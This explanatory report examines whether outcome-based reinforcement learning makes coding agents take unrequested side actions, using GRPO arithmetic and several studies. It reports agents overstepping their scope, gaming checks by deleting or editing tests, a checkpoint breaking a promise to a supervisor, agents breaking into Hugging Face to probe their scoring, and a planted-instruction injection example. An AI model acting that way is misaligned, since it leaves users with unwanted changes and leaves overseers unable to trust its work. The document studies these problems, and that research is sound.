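# Outcome-based training and AI agents that do more than they were asked

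## What unrequested side actions are and how agents are trained on outcomes

An AI coding agent is a language model that can act on a software project. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and checks the results, sometimes for hundreds of steps, until it returns a finished change. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes them more likely to repeat approaches that succeeded. The agents also do things nobody asked for. It is hard to say whether the training causes this without defining what counts as an extra action and what exactly the training rewards.

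Suppose a project contains a function that reads dates, and it rejects the 31st of any month because one line tests for `day < 31` instead of `day <= 31`. The user asks an agent to fix this, and the agent corrects the line. It then rewrites a helper function that splits the text into day, month and year, adds checks that reject empty or badly formed input, adds a command-line option for choosing the date format, and upgrades the date library the project depends on. The function now accepts the 31st, and every test passes.

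### Sorting the extras

Some unrequested work is part of the job. The agent would have had to import a constant if the corrected line had needed one from another file, or update the code that calls the function if the correction had changed what it returns. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) counts both as acceptable initiative, along with running the tests, reading files and suggesting an improvement in prose without carrying it out. A side action, by contrast, is one that the user did not request and the task did not need.

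The rewritten helper is a case of over-editing, which means changing more code than a correct fix requires. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) say in *When Models Edit Too Much* that a useful repair should be correct, easy to review and faithful to the original code. Somebody has to review the new helper even though it may well be better than the old one. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PreciseCoder* that the effort of reviewing a repair grows with the size of the edit, not the size of the bug.

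The command-line option is an added feature. It does something new, which the user must now document, maintain or take out again.

The input checks are harder to classify. They may be a precautionary step, meaning an extra action that raises the chance of passing whatever evaluation the work will face, whether or not the user would want it. An agent that cannot see the tests cannot rule out that one of them feeds the parser an empty string, and guarding against empty strings takes only three lines. The label describes the action's effect on the chance of passing and does not assume that the agent worked this out. Other labels can also apply, since any measure of patch size will count the same three lines as over-editing.

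Upgrading the library changes not only the code in question but also the environment the whole project runs in. Other actions outside the code include deleting files, sending email, spending money and widening access to a system. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes all of these as side effects. Harm from such actions is often harder to undo than an unwanted code edit. A developer can reverse an edit in seconds with version control, the software that keeps every earlier state of a project, but version control cannot recall a sent email.

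### Why the line depends on the user

Whether the agent overstepped depends on the scope of the request, not on which of these labels fits the action. The scope is what the request authorises, in words or by reasonable implication, and acting outside it, in code or anywhere else, is overreach. The new helper would have been part of the request if the user had added "clean it up while you're in there". The library upgrade would have broken an explicit limit if the user had written "only touch the parser file". Most requests contain neither phrase, so the agent has to infer the scope.

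Lim and Neo call this scope the effective mandate and define it as what a reasonable user would understand they had authorised, given the literal request, any stated limits, any permissive phrases and any approvals earlier in the session. They test each doubtful action by asking whether the task strictly required it, whether a reasonable user who read the full change would be surprised or annoyed, and whether it crossed a stated limit or only an implicit expectation. A second language model applies these tests and grades the session from 1 to 10. Rewriting a helper and saying so gets about a 4, a refactor across several files that the agent never mentions gets a 6, and silently deleting failing tests gets an 8. An unauthorised rewrite gets the same grade whether or not it was done well.

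*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. Let A be the set of actions that a prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action is overeager if it lies outside A and either changes something (a file, a process, a network connection) or reads from a place on a list of sensitive ones, such as the folder that holds a user's access keys. This definition classifies each action as overeager or not, whereas Lim and Neo assign a grade. The difficulty is in determining A, because somebody still has to decide what the user implied.

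The developers' documents differ in how much they leave to the model's judgement. OpenAI requires the model to keep strictly to an agreed scope and to ask for approval before acting outside it, even when the action seems to be in the user's best interest. The product itself may set the scope, as with a coding assistant whose limits everyone understands. In OpenAI's example, which is close to the date parser, a user asks for a fix to a memory leak and the model adds the one missing call that frees the memory. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document, want requests read "neither too literally nor too liberally". A model that notices other bugs while fixing one should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Both documents also warn against too much caution. OpenAI is concerned that users who must confirm every trivial step will learn to confirm without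 reading.

So the smallest possible change is not always the one the user wants. Many users would welcome a guard against empty dates, for example. Comparing an agent's patch with the smallest correct repair can therefore show fairly objectively that an edit was unneeded, but not that it was unwanted.

### Incapacity, injected instructions and reward hacking

An agent that fails to fix the parser, or breaks something by mistake while fixing it, lacks skill, but an agent can also overreach while fully completing its task. Qu and colleagues give the example of a request to tidy a folder of five files: two junk files, two project files and an old settings file that holds the only copy of the project's live passwords. An agent that deletes everything has removed the junk, as asked, but has also destroyed the passwords. They class this as a problem of authorisation rather than capability, though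 the two overlap because working out what a user meant is itself a skill. More capable models should overreach less if the cause is mostly a failure of that skill, but further training of the same sort could make overreach worse if it is a habit that training rewards.

Side actions, in the sense used here, arise from an honest request with no attacker present. Attackers can cause unrequested actions too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a summary of an article on productivity, and the article contains a planted instruction to search the user's email and forward certain messages. If the agent obeys, the cause is the planted text, and the remedy is to distrust such text. Side actions also differ from scheming and sabotage because the overeager agent is still trying to do what the user wanted, whereas a scheming model, as Lim and Neo put the contrast, works towards goals that diverge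 from the user's.

Reward hacking, which is more closely related, means earning the training score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. An agent would be reward hacking if it made the parser return the right answer only for the one date in the test, or if it deleted the test. Askell and Carlsmith write that a model that can't find a good general solution should tell the user rather than write code that treats the test cases as exceptions. The agent in the example took unrequested actions, but it was not reward hacking because it did fix the bug.

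Reward hacking and unrequested side actions overlap when an action is both unauthorised and self-defeating. The standard example is deleting a test. Lim and Neo treat gaming the success signal as a separate category but still count a deleted test as overeager, whatever the motive. Reward hacking and side actions may also share an origin, since both can become common when the score leaves out some of what the user cares about. But an agent working on a user's laptop isn't being scored, so an extra step there can be at most a habit learned from earlier rewards. This is one reason it is hard to tell whether outcome-based training causes side actions by watching agents at work.

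### How an agent learns from outcomes

Training starts with pretraining. A computer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model is good at predicting how passages from a huge collection of text continue. Much of that text is program code. The pretrained model can complete a function but does not consistently carry out requests.

The next stage is imitation, in which engineers show the model examples of the work they want and adjust its weights so that it reproduces them. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write programmers' patches, using 19,000 reported problems, each paired with the patch a programmer proposed for it. For agents, the examples can be whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt at a task. A model trained this way picks up the habits in its examples,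 including tidying neighbouring code if the programmers did that.

Reinforcement learning needs no model answer, only a way to score attempts. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, call it a standard stage in training coding agents. It proved itself first on mathematics and short programs, and developers have since extended it to long tasks in real projects. Their own run, on an existing model called Kimi K2.7 Code, shows the procedure:

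1. The system picks 16 tasks. A typical one is a copy of a real project, frozen at some version, with a written request for a change.
2. The model makes eight separate attempts at each task in an isolated copy of the project. Chance plays a part in its choices, so the attempts differ.
3. When an attempt ends, an automatic check runs on the final state of the project and returns a number.
4. The training algorithm compares the eight numbers for a task and adjusts the weights so that attempts above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely.
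5. The system moves on to the next 16 tasks.

If all eight attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from that task. Otherwise, the adjustment applies to everything the model wrote in an attempt, including steps that did not affect the result.

The number in step 3 is an outcome reward, a training score that depends only on whether the finished task passes a check, not on how the agent did it. The reward can be all or nothing, or it can give credit for partial success. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the all-or-nothing version as a standard recipe for software agents.

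Throughout, the model works inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, permissions and standing instructions. Mehta and colleagues trained their model in a minimal harness that offered little more than a command line, then tested it in that harness and two others. Harnesses make it harder to identify the cause of an agent's behavior, because one may make the agent stop and ask where another lets it proceed. Two products built on the same model can therefore behave differently for reasons unrelated to its training.

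### What a coding check contains and what it misses

The usual check follows SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 tasks that Jimenez and colleagues built from real problem reports and the changes that resolved them. Each task has at least one test that fails on the old code and should pass after the agent's change. Other tests, a median of 51 per task, already pass and must keep passing. An agent resolves a task if its patch applies and all the tests pass, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

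Mehta and colleagues turned the same two groups of tests into a graded score. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests scores 0.

Suppose one attempt at the date parser changes only the faulty line and another makes the same correction along with all the extras. If both pass, both get full marks. *SWE-RM*, a 2025 paper on scoring agents without running their code, notes that this kind of feedback cannot distinguish trajectories that lead to the same outcome. The score does not depend on the size of the patch, which files the agent touched, whether it asked before acting, or whether it deleted anything that no test uses. The check also doesn't include the user's request, so it cannot tell a requested feature from an invented one. In the folder-tidying case, a check that covered only the rubbish files would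 give full marks to the agent that destroyed the passwords.

Tests do restrain some side actions. If the upgraded library changes how the project prints dates, and an existing test covers printing, the score drops. Under the rule that Mehta and colleagues used, it drops to zero. Their task descriptions also state what must stay unchanged. But a side action lowers the score only if it breaks something that somebody thought to test.

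Developers still have good reasons to use these checks. Programming is unusual in that a machine can verify much of the work by running it, at low cost and without human review. Even the modest run by Mehta and colleagues, with 1,700 tasks, produced nearly 14,000 attempts, far more than a team of reviewers could read carefully. Testable tasks are also plentiful, because a change that programmers have already accepted into a project often comes with its own tests. The KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that turned such changes into more than 100,000 testable environments in 12 programming languages. The method also works, as training raised the Kimi model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 67.4% to 82.0%.

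Some developers also use training signals other than the outcome. *SWE-RL* (2025) describes an early alternative that runs no tests and instead rewards similarity between the model's patch and the one the programmer wrote. Large unrelated edits would presumably lower that score. The KwaiKAT team found that selecting trajectories by final test success alone was misleading, because some passing attempts relied on hard-coded answers or tampered tests. To choose which trajectories the model learns from, the team therefore also scores how the agent worked, including how small it kept its patch. A released model may have been trained on several such signals, and an unrequested edit could come from any of them, from the examples the model imitated, or from the instructions in its harness.

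## How a reward for success could favour extra actions

Training with an outcome reward makes unrequested actions more common only if attempts that contain them score better, on average, than attempts that do not. If the reward simply ignores these actions, the agent might take as many of them as it did before training.

A reward for success could favour extra actions because they help an attempt pass, because they accompany other habits that help, or because the alternative was to stop and ask a user who was not there. Extra actions that make no difference to the score could also persist from earlier stages of training, since the reward does not discourage them.

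### How the algorithm assigns credit

A common algorithm for comparing a group of attempts at the same task is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It gives each attempt a number called its advantage, which Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define in this way:

*advantage = (attempt's reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

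The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. The update makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the date parser. Eight include extras, and six of those pass. The other eight change only what the fix needs, and four of those pass. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the group's mean is 10/16, or 0.625, and its standard deviation is 0.484. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29. The attempts with extras average (6 × 0.77 − 2 × 1.29)/8, or +0.26, and the minimal attempts average −0.26, so the update makes extras more common even though the reward depends only on passing.

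Now suppose that five of the eight attempts pass in each half. The mean and standard deviation stay the same, but both averages become zero, because extra actions are rewarded in successful attempts and penalised by an equal total amount in failed ones. Giving every step of a successful attempt the same score therefore makes irrelevant actions more common only if they appear more often in successes than in failures. Chance can produce such a difference within a single group (about four groups in five would split unevenly even with equal underlying chances), but these differences mostly cancel over thousands of groups.

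Soubki and colleagues derive the general rule that the change in how common a trait is, from one update to the next, equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each output's probability. Biologists call this the Price equation and use it to describe how the average of a trait shifts under natural selection. In the group of 16, if an update multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by 1.06 and of every failing one by 0.90, the share of attempts with extras rises from 50% to (6 × 1.06 + 2 × 0.90)/16, or 51%. The increase is small, but a training run may include hundreds or thousands of updates.

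### Extras that help an attempt pass

Extra actions raise the pass rate most directly when the agent is unsure which changes are needed. Suppose it cannot tell whether the date bug is in the parser (60% likely) or the helper function (40%). If it edits only the parser, it passes 60% of the time. If it edits both, it passes nearly every time, provided that neither edit breaks anything, although one of the edits is always unnecessary. Adding the guard against empty strings works the same way when the agent cannot see the tests.

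The more often tests check for things the request leaves out, the more an agent gains by taking extra actions as insurance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes training the language model Beam on software tasks after removing those whose tests enforced requirements the agent had no way to know. To find them, a second model searched each task for cases where the request had several reasonable readings but the tests accepted only some. Where practical, it wrote an alternative solution to demonstrate the mismatch. Removing these tasks reduces the reward an agent can expect from guessing at unstated requirements.

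Reflection also deliberately varied how much detail its command-line task descriptions gave. The shortest descriptions leave out requirements that an agent could infer from context or common sense. The agent then has to do things the user never mentioned, and it gets the same score whether it learns to infer what people need or to cover every case it can think of.

A reward for success can also favour side actions outside the code. For software tasks, Reflection tested the submitted patch in a separate environment to stop agents from tampering with the tests. Nothing else the agent did in its own workspace directly affected the score. Installing a package or killing a stuck process might still help it run the code and get the patch right, so such steps can earn credit and carry almost no penalty.

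An experiment by Soubki and colleagues produced a habit of this general kind. They trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, on four-option arithmetic questions, each with a hint that another person had suggested some answer. Only correct answers earned a reward. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model's reliance on them stayed near zero. When they were right half the time, one of three runs learned to follow almost every hint, including wrong ones, as did two of three runs at both 75% and 90%. The model was able to learn the arithmetic, since it reached 99% on questions without hints when it was trained without them. Following a fairly reliable hint had raised its chances of being right early in training, and in some runs it kept relying on hints. Runs with the same reward and the same kind of data developed opposite habits, which matters for anyone looking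 for the effects of training in released models.

### Extras that accompany success

Tidying a helper function doesn't help the tests pass. But the model may tidy mostly on attempts where it has read the surrounding code closely, and close reading does help it find the bug. Attempts with tidying would then pass more often and get the same +0.26 as before.

Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, and they built a simulation in which the trait has no effect on the reward. It has 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Every action either has the trait or lacks it, and each has a hidden quality that alone sets its chance of a reward. They varied how closely the trait went with quality and trained with GRPO for 2,000 updates. The trait spread when it went with high quality and declined when it went with low quality, although the reward function was the same.

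Something similar happened inside a real model of two billion parameters as it trained on arithmetic word problems. The researchers tracked 15 internal features, which are recurring patterns of activity in the network. The five initially associated with correct answers generally grew stronger, the five associated with wrong answers generally weakened, and five unrelated ones stayed near their starting levels overall. The Price equation matched the step-by-step changes with a correlation of 0.98. The equation accounts for changes at each step but does not forecast a whole run, because the link between a trait and success can change as the model learns.

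An outcome reward could also lead coding agents to take fewer extra actions, if those actions are more common in failed attempts. An agent that has not understood a bug often changes one file after another. If sprawling patches come mostly from such attempts, an outcome reward will make patches smaller. Whether the reward increases or reduces extra actions depends on the particular model and tasks, so nobody can predict it from the reward alone.

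### Questions that nobody answers

An agent unsure whether it may upgrade the date library could ask. But in a training run like the one by Mehta and colleagues, it works alone in an isolated copy of the project, so an attempt that stops to ask leaves the bug in place and scores zero. Guessing has some chance of passing, so training pushes the agent towards guessing even when the guess is poor.

The strength of that push depends on how much the developer rewards holding back. For factual questions, Reflection gave Beam 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining to answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A typical coding check gives 0 for declining, which lowers that threshold from 50% to zero.

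Reflection's experience also shows that training can readily change how often a model asks questions. The company trained one of the two models it later combined into Beam on tasks with a simulated user who often withheld details until asked. Afterwards, the model asked users needless questions in other kinds of conversation. Reflection then added penalties for unnecessary follow-up questions and for asking for clarification instead of answering, and the questions became less frequent. This evidence comes from conversations rather than code repairs, and the model asked too much rather than too little. Still, if rewarding questions in some tasks led the model to ask too many elsewhere, training that doesn't reward them could plausibly lead a model to ask too few, even where a question would be useful.

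### Habits that nothing removes

A model may also arrive at reinforcement learning with the habit already formed, for instance from imitating programmers who tidy as they go.

Reflection gives an equation for how training changes the frequency of a behaviour. Let π be the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and let g be how far those attempts outscore the rest, in standard deviations. The log-odds of the behaviour, ln(π/(1 − π)), change at a rate of about 2κη·g·π(1 − π), where κη is a constant of the training recipe. In the group of 16, π is 0.5 and g is 0.25/0.484, or 0.52. If g is near zero, the behaviour stays at the rate it had before reinforcement learning, which Reflection calls "frozen". Harmless tidying that neither raises nor lowers the score would therefore be about as common after training as before.

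The factor π(1 − π) also means that rare behaviours spread slowly. With the same advantage, the log-odds of a habit present in 5% of attempts change about a fifth as fast as those of a habit present in half of them. Training cannot reinforce an action that the model never tries. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores the same dependence on the starting point, which it describes as the rich getting richer. A habit acquired by imitation can therefore be reinforced faster than a better one that the model seldom tries.

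Reflection fitted the constant on one run and used a version of the equation to predict the gain in reward across 318 runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor based on what the model could already solve in several tries. The company also correctly predicted whether certain faults of writing style, such as heavy templates and unnecessary formatting, would grow or shrink under different rewards. It did not test whether unrequested edits follow the same curve.

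If the behaviour merely persists through reinforcement learning, outcome rewards did not cause it but only failed to remove it. However, the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning can be hard to separate. Reflection used an earlier version of its own model to generate the examples for Beam's imitation stage, keeping those that were correct and of good quality. A habit that reinforcement learning strengthened in one version could therefore pass to the next through imitation. Comparing the newer model before and after its own reinforcement learning would not detect this effect.

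### Regressions, length limits and penalties

Several ordinary features of training discourage extra actions. The most important is that every additional edit can break something. In the group of 16, if the extras had broken an existing test in two of the six successful attempts that included them, four of eight attempts would have passed both with and without extras, and the reward would have favoured neither. With three such breakages, it would have favoured the attempts without extras.

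Training can also discourage long attempts. Reflection stops an attempt that reaches its text limit and gives it no credit for correctness, and it favours shorter solutions among those that are equally correct. It also sets time limits, but it discards attempts that exceed them, so the model doesn't learn from them.

Even a small length penalty can have a large effect on easy tasks. Suppose all 16 attempts pass and the eight with extras lose 0.02 for being longer. The mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the attempts with extras get −1 and the minimal ones get +1, which is a stronger push than the one towards extras in the original example. Where extras raise the pass rate by 25 points, the same 0.02 has little effect. A length penalty therefore tends to remove useless extras and leave precautionary ones. Reflection's trainer loses much of this effect because it discards groups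 whose rewards have saturated. Length is also a poor measure of scope, since a single short command can delete a folder.

Developers could instead penalise the extras directly. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting λ times the amount of the unwanted trait from the task reward. In the group of 16, attempts with extras earn 0.75 on average and minimal ones 0.5, so a λ of 0.25 cancels the push towards extras and anything larger reverses it. At 0.4, after rewards are normalised within the group, attempts with extras average −0.16 and those without average +0.16. If the penalty applied only to attempts that pass, λ would have to exceed one third to reverse the push. The penalty has to outweigh whatever the extras add to the chance of passing, so a λ that suits one kind of task may be too small for another.

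The effect of penalising extra actions depends on why the model took them. If they caused the additional passes, dropping them moves the model towards the 50% pass rate of the minimal attempts. If they only accompanied careful reading, the model can stop tidying, keep reading carefully and pass as often as before. Either way, someone has to measure the extra actions, and if the measure counts necessary edits as extra, the penalty will also apply to good repairs.

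### Paying for the measurable part of a job

Economists have studied much the same problem in the design of pay. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee whose employer can measure only some parts of the job. A strong bonus for the measurable parts draws effort away from the rest when the two compete for the employee's attention. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect what the tests don't cover. In such cases, the employer can do better with a weak bonus or a fixed salary.

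The condition that the parts of the task compete also applies to coding agents, where working code is the measured part and staying in scope is the unmeasured part. If a small patch passes the tests as often as a large one, the two parts do not compete, and there is no reason to expect the agent to become less restrained.

The remedy carries over less well to GRPO, where halving the reward for a pass also halves the standard deviation of the rewards and so leaves the advantages unchanged. To weaken the incentive, a developer has to train for fewer steps or add another term to the reward that competes with the success signal.

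In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described the corresponding problem for machines, which they called negative side effects. Their example is a robot that knocks over a vase in its path while carrying a box across a room. An objective that covers only the box gives no weight to anything else in the room, so the robot will do large damage for a small gain. The advantage formula has the same property, because it reinforces any action that raises the pass rate even slightly, however much the user would have minded. They discussed several remedies, including penalties on an agent's effects on its environment.

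Indifference to side effects can explain why a robot breaks a vase, since the direct path saves time. It is a weaker explanation for why an agent rewrites a working helper function, which adds work for no evident return. To explain the rewriting, we have to assume that it reduces the risk of failure, accompanies a useful habit, or was present before training began.

### Habits that work on many kinds of task

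Training on coding tasks would matter less if models kept each habit to the project where it was rewarded. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce trait selection decomposition, a framework that measures the separate pressures making a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They tested it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does that.

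Variety in training tasks could favour habits that help everywhere over tricks that work on only one kind of task. If 10,000 attempts are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn credit. With a hundred kinds, it has 100. A habit that helps everywhere has 10,000 chances in both cases. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a toy mathematical model, similarly finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, even if it is rare at the start. A commenter on the essay added that this requires credit earned in one environment to carry over to others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which derives an equation similar to Reflection's, allows for this with a term that links each trajectory to others, including responses to different prompts.

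Covering every case that a test might check is a habit that is useful across many tasks, and an agent can do it without reasoning explicitly about scores. If the prediction holds for side actions, precautionary steps should appear in unfamiliar projects and in ordinary use more readily than tricks learned on one kind of task. But reading the request closely and following it is just as general a habit and also helps pass tests, so the variety of training tasks does not by itself determine which habit training strengthens more.

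### Training at the edge of a model's ability

*We need to RL less*, an essay about reward hacking, argues that the problem arises because developers train models on tasks they can barely solve, which leaves no slack for anything except completing the task. A model that also cares about the user's wishes, or about its own principles, then loses out to one that cares only about the score. The essay relies on the blogger 1a3orn, who maintains that the best training tasks are those a model usually fails in one try but passes within 64. 1a3orn also cites Anthropic research in which an internal pattern resembling desperation became active as a model's tests kept failing, and was linked to gaming the tests. The essay proposes using tasks that the model passes about once in four tries.

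The advantage formula supports part of this. When every attempt passes and length isn't penalised, all the advantages are zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages restraint. When one attempt in 64 passes, that attempt gets an advantage of about +7.9, compared with +1.7 for each success on a task with a one-in-four pass rate. Very hard tasks therefore push the model to copy everything in a few lucky attempts, including the extra actions. But over many groups, the effect on an extra action that doesn't change the chance of passing still averages zero, however hard the tasks are. Training discourages restraint on average only where restraint lowers the chance of passing. That isn't guaranteed on hard tasks, because an agent can just as well fail by using up its budget on extra actions.

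The premise also overstates what developers do. Reflection rejected tasks if all or most attempts in a group failed, or if nearly all succeeded. Tasks also become easier for a model as it trains. Beam reliably solved about 10% of its competitive programming problems at the start of training and about 70% at the end. Under Reflection's equation, reward rises fastest when scores within a group vary most. For pass-or-fail scores, that happens at a pass rate of one half. By that measure, a task the model passes one time in four puts about three and a half times as much pressure on it as a task it passes one time in 64, so the essay's remedy could increase the pressure per group of attempts.

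Replies to the essay focus on what would be lost. In one, a user recalls asking Anthropic's model Fable to try to find out how a video game mechanic worked, which no one on the internet knew. The model found the game's code, worked around a download limit, fetched 84 MB of decompiled source and reported the answer. The user had not asked for any of those steps but was delighted with them. This kind of persistence is much of what people value in agents, but it could also lead an agent to exceed the limits of a request.

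Another reply suggests why easier tasks might still be worth using. If a hard task improves a model's capability ten times as much as an easier one but adds a hundred times as much misalignment, a lab could use ten times as many easier tasks and reach the same capability with a tenth of the misalignment. The commenter presented these figures as a conjecture and saw no way yet to confirm it or rule it out. The conjecture does at least make the claim about slack measurable, since someone could compare how much unwanted behaviour comes with each unit of capability at different levels of difficulty.

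### What the theory predicts

The possible causes leave different traces in training data and in finished models.

| Possible cause | What should follow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Extras help attempts pass | Precautionary steps grow during reinforcement learning, most of all where requests are vague; penalising them lowers the pass rate | Extras grow just as fast where the tests check only what the request states |
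| Extras accompany success | Purely cosmetic edits grow too; a penalty removes them at little cost | Attempts with cosmetic edits pass no more often than others at the same task |
| Questions score nothing | Agents ask less after training without users, and more after training with simulated users who answer | The rate of asking is the same after both |
| Earlier training taught the habit | The model shows it at a similar rate before and after reinforcement learning | The rate climbs steeply during reinforcement learning |

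The most direct test would be to sample many attempts at each task from a model at the start of reinforcement learning, then compare the pass rates of attempts with and without extra actions. The comparison has to be made within each task, because hard tasks tend to produce both larger patches and more failures. Pooling them with easy tasks would make extra actions look harmful even if they helped every time. An outcome reward should make extra actions more common if attempts that include them pass more often than those that don't, and less common if they pass less often.

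Finished patches provide weaker evidence about why an agent makes extra edits. If a researcher removes an edit and the tests still pass, the edit was unneeded in that instance, but the habit of making extra edits may still have increased the agent's reward in training. For example, an agent that is unsure whether a bug is in the parser or the helper might edit both. One edit will always be unnecessary for passing the tests, but the agent will pass more often than one that guesses a single place to edit.

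## Models compared before and after reinforcement learning

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at successive points in training. The most direct way to test whether outcome rewards make side actions more common is to give each checkpoint from one training run the same unfamiliar tasks and count the side actions.

### What a fair comparison needs

The reward in such a run would have to depend only on the result of the final check, since a length limit or a score for small patches would discourage the agent from doing more than it was asked. The harness would also have to stay the same, because in *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark of overreach on harmless requests, the harness accounted for most of the explained variation and the underlying model for much less.

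The requests should leave the agent to infer their scope, as most real requests do, and for some of them a simulated user should be available to answer questions. Scoring could build on the 500 scenarios Qu and colleagues made to detect actions outside a request. Later checkpoints may work longer on each task, which gives them more chances to do something extra, so extra actions should be counted per step as well as per attempt. If the share of attempts with extra actions rose from 10% to 15%, distinguishing that rise from chance would take about 700 attempts per checkpoint, or more if many attempts share a task.

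The comparison would need more than one training run, since Soubki and colleagues' runs diverged. A control run could use the same number of rewards, assigned at random, to show how much a model's habits drift when rewards don't depend on success.

A brief search found no published study that meets these conditions, though one may exist. The closest studies each lack something important, usually a count of side actions.

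### A coding model at both ends of one run

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B three times from the same starting weights, each time in a different harness. Each run used 2,699 software tasks, with eight attempts at each and an all-or-nothing outcome reward. In the OpenHands harness, the model's resolve rate on a standard set of 500 SWE-bench tasks rose from 64.0% to 70.4%.

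The model also did far more work on each task after training. In the OpenHands run, the average attempt grew from 46.6 turns to 83.1. The share of attempts in which the model reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and it examined 6.9 files before its first edit, up from 3.5. A pass-or-fail reward can evidently make an agent more thorough than it was told to be. But rereading a file doesn't change the project, and Lim and Neo count it as acceptable initiative.

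The results are less informative about edits. Failed attempts that changed the wrong file fell from 6.4% to 3.0% of the 500 tasks, so the model got better at finding the fault. Du and colleagues did not score successful patches for unrequested changes, so it is unknown whether the model's patches also became narrower.

The harness affected what the model learned as well as how it behaved. With the same starting model and tasks, the average response grew from 43,500 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to 90,900 in OpenHands, but only from about 41,000 to 51,000 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. A before-and-after test might therefore produce different results in different harnesses.

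Du and colleagues ran each main configuration only once. Their starting model could already resolve 64% of the tasks, so it had almost certainly had some training as an agent, and the comparison shows the effect of adding more. They have released the trained models, so anyone with the computing power could run the starting and final weights through scenarios like those of Qu and colleagues to get the missing count.

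### Four stages of an o3 training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The paper tested how much the model's behaviour depended on what it believed was rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

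To measure what they call reward-seeking, the researchers changed a model's beliefs about what its grader prefers. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy tends to write in the style it associates with the grader, their styles will differ, and the size of that difference is the measure of reward-seeking.

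The gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, averaged over three styles and 14 sets of coding tasks. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The growth was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on a set of programming exercises that the model worked through as an agent, which are closer to the work this report covers.

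One of the three styles was defensive error handling, in which code catches an error and returns a fallback value instead of stopping. It resembles the guard against empty dates in the parser example. But the experiment measured whether the model's use of such code followed its beliefs about the grader, not whether training made it add more. A reward-seeking model should write more guards if it expects hidden tests to include unusual inputs, and fewer if it expects the grader to prefer short patches, so reward-seeking could increase or reduce unrequested code. It clearly increased it in one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, where the model inserted unrelated text-parsing code because a grading file in its workspace checked for that pattern.

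In another of their experiments, which comes closer to overreach, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing the task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards completion, and 9% after reading that it rewards honesty. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

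The early and late checkpoints differed in how strongly the model's restraint depended on its beliefs about scoring. The baselines don't show that training taught the model to break promises. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise close to 87% of the time, and the early one well over 40% of the time. The result comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short tasks.

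Højmark and colleagues then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, rewarding accepted solutions without supervising how the models reached them. Both models learned to pass by editing the unit-test files. On one of the coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This is the clearest case of an outcome reward producing an edit that nobody requested, but it is also a reward hack that depended on the model being able to change its own tests. Du and colleagues saw the same behaviour, at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%, before they began to withhold the tests until grading and undo any changes to test files.

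AI agents have also shown an interest in scoring outside such experiments. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the evaluation group METR concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. How training produces such motives is still an open question, and The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to investigate it.

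### Sibling models and tempting shortcuts

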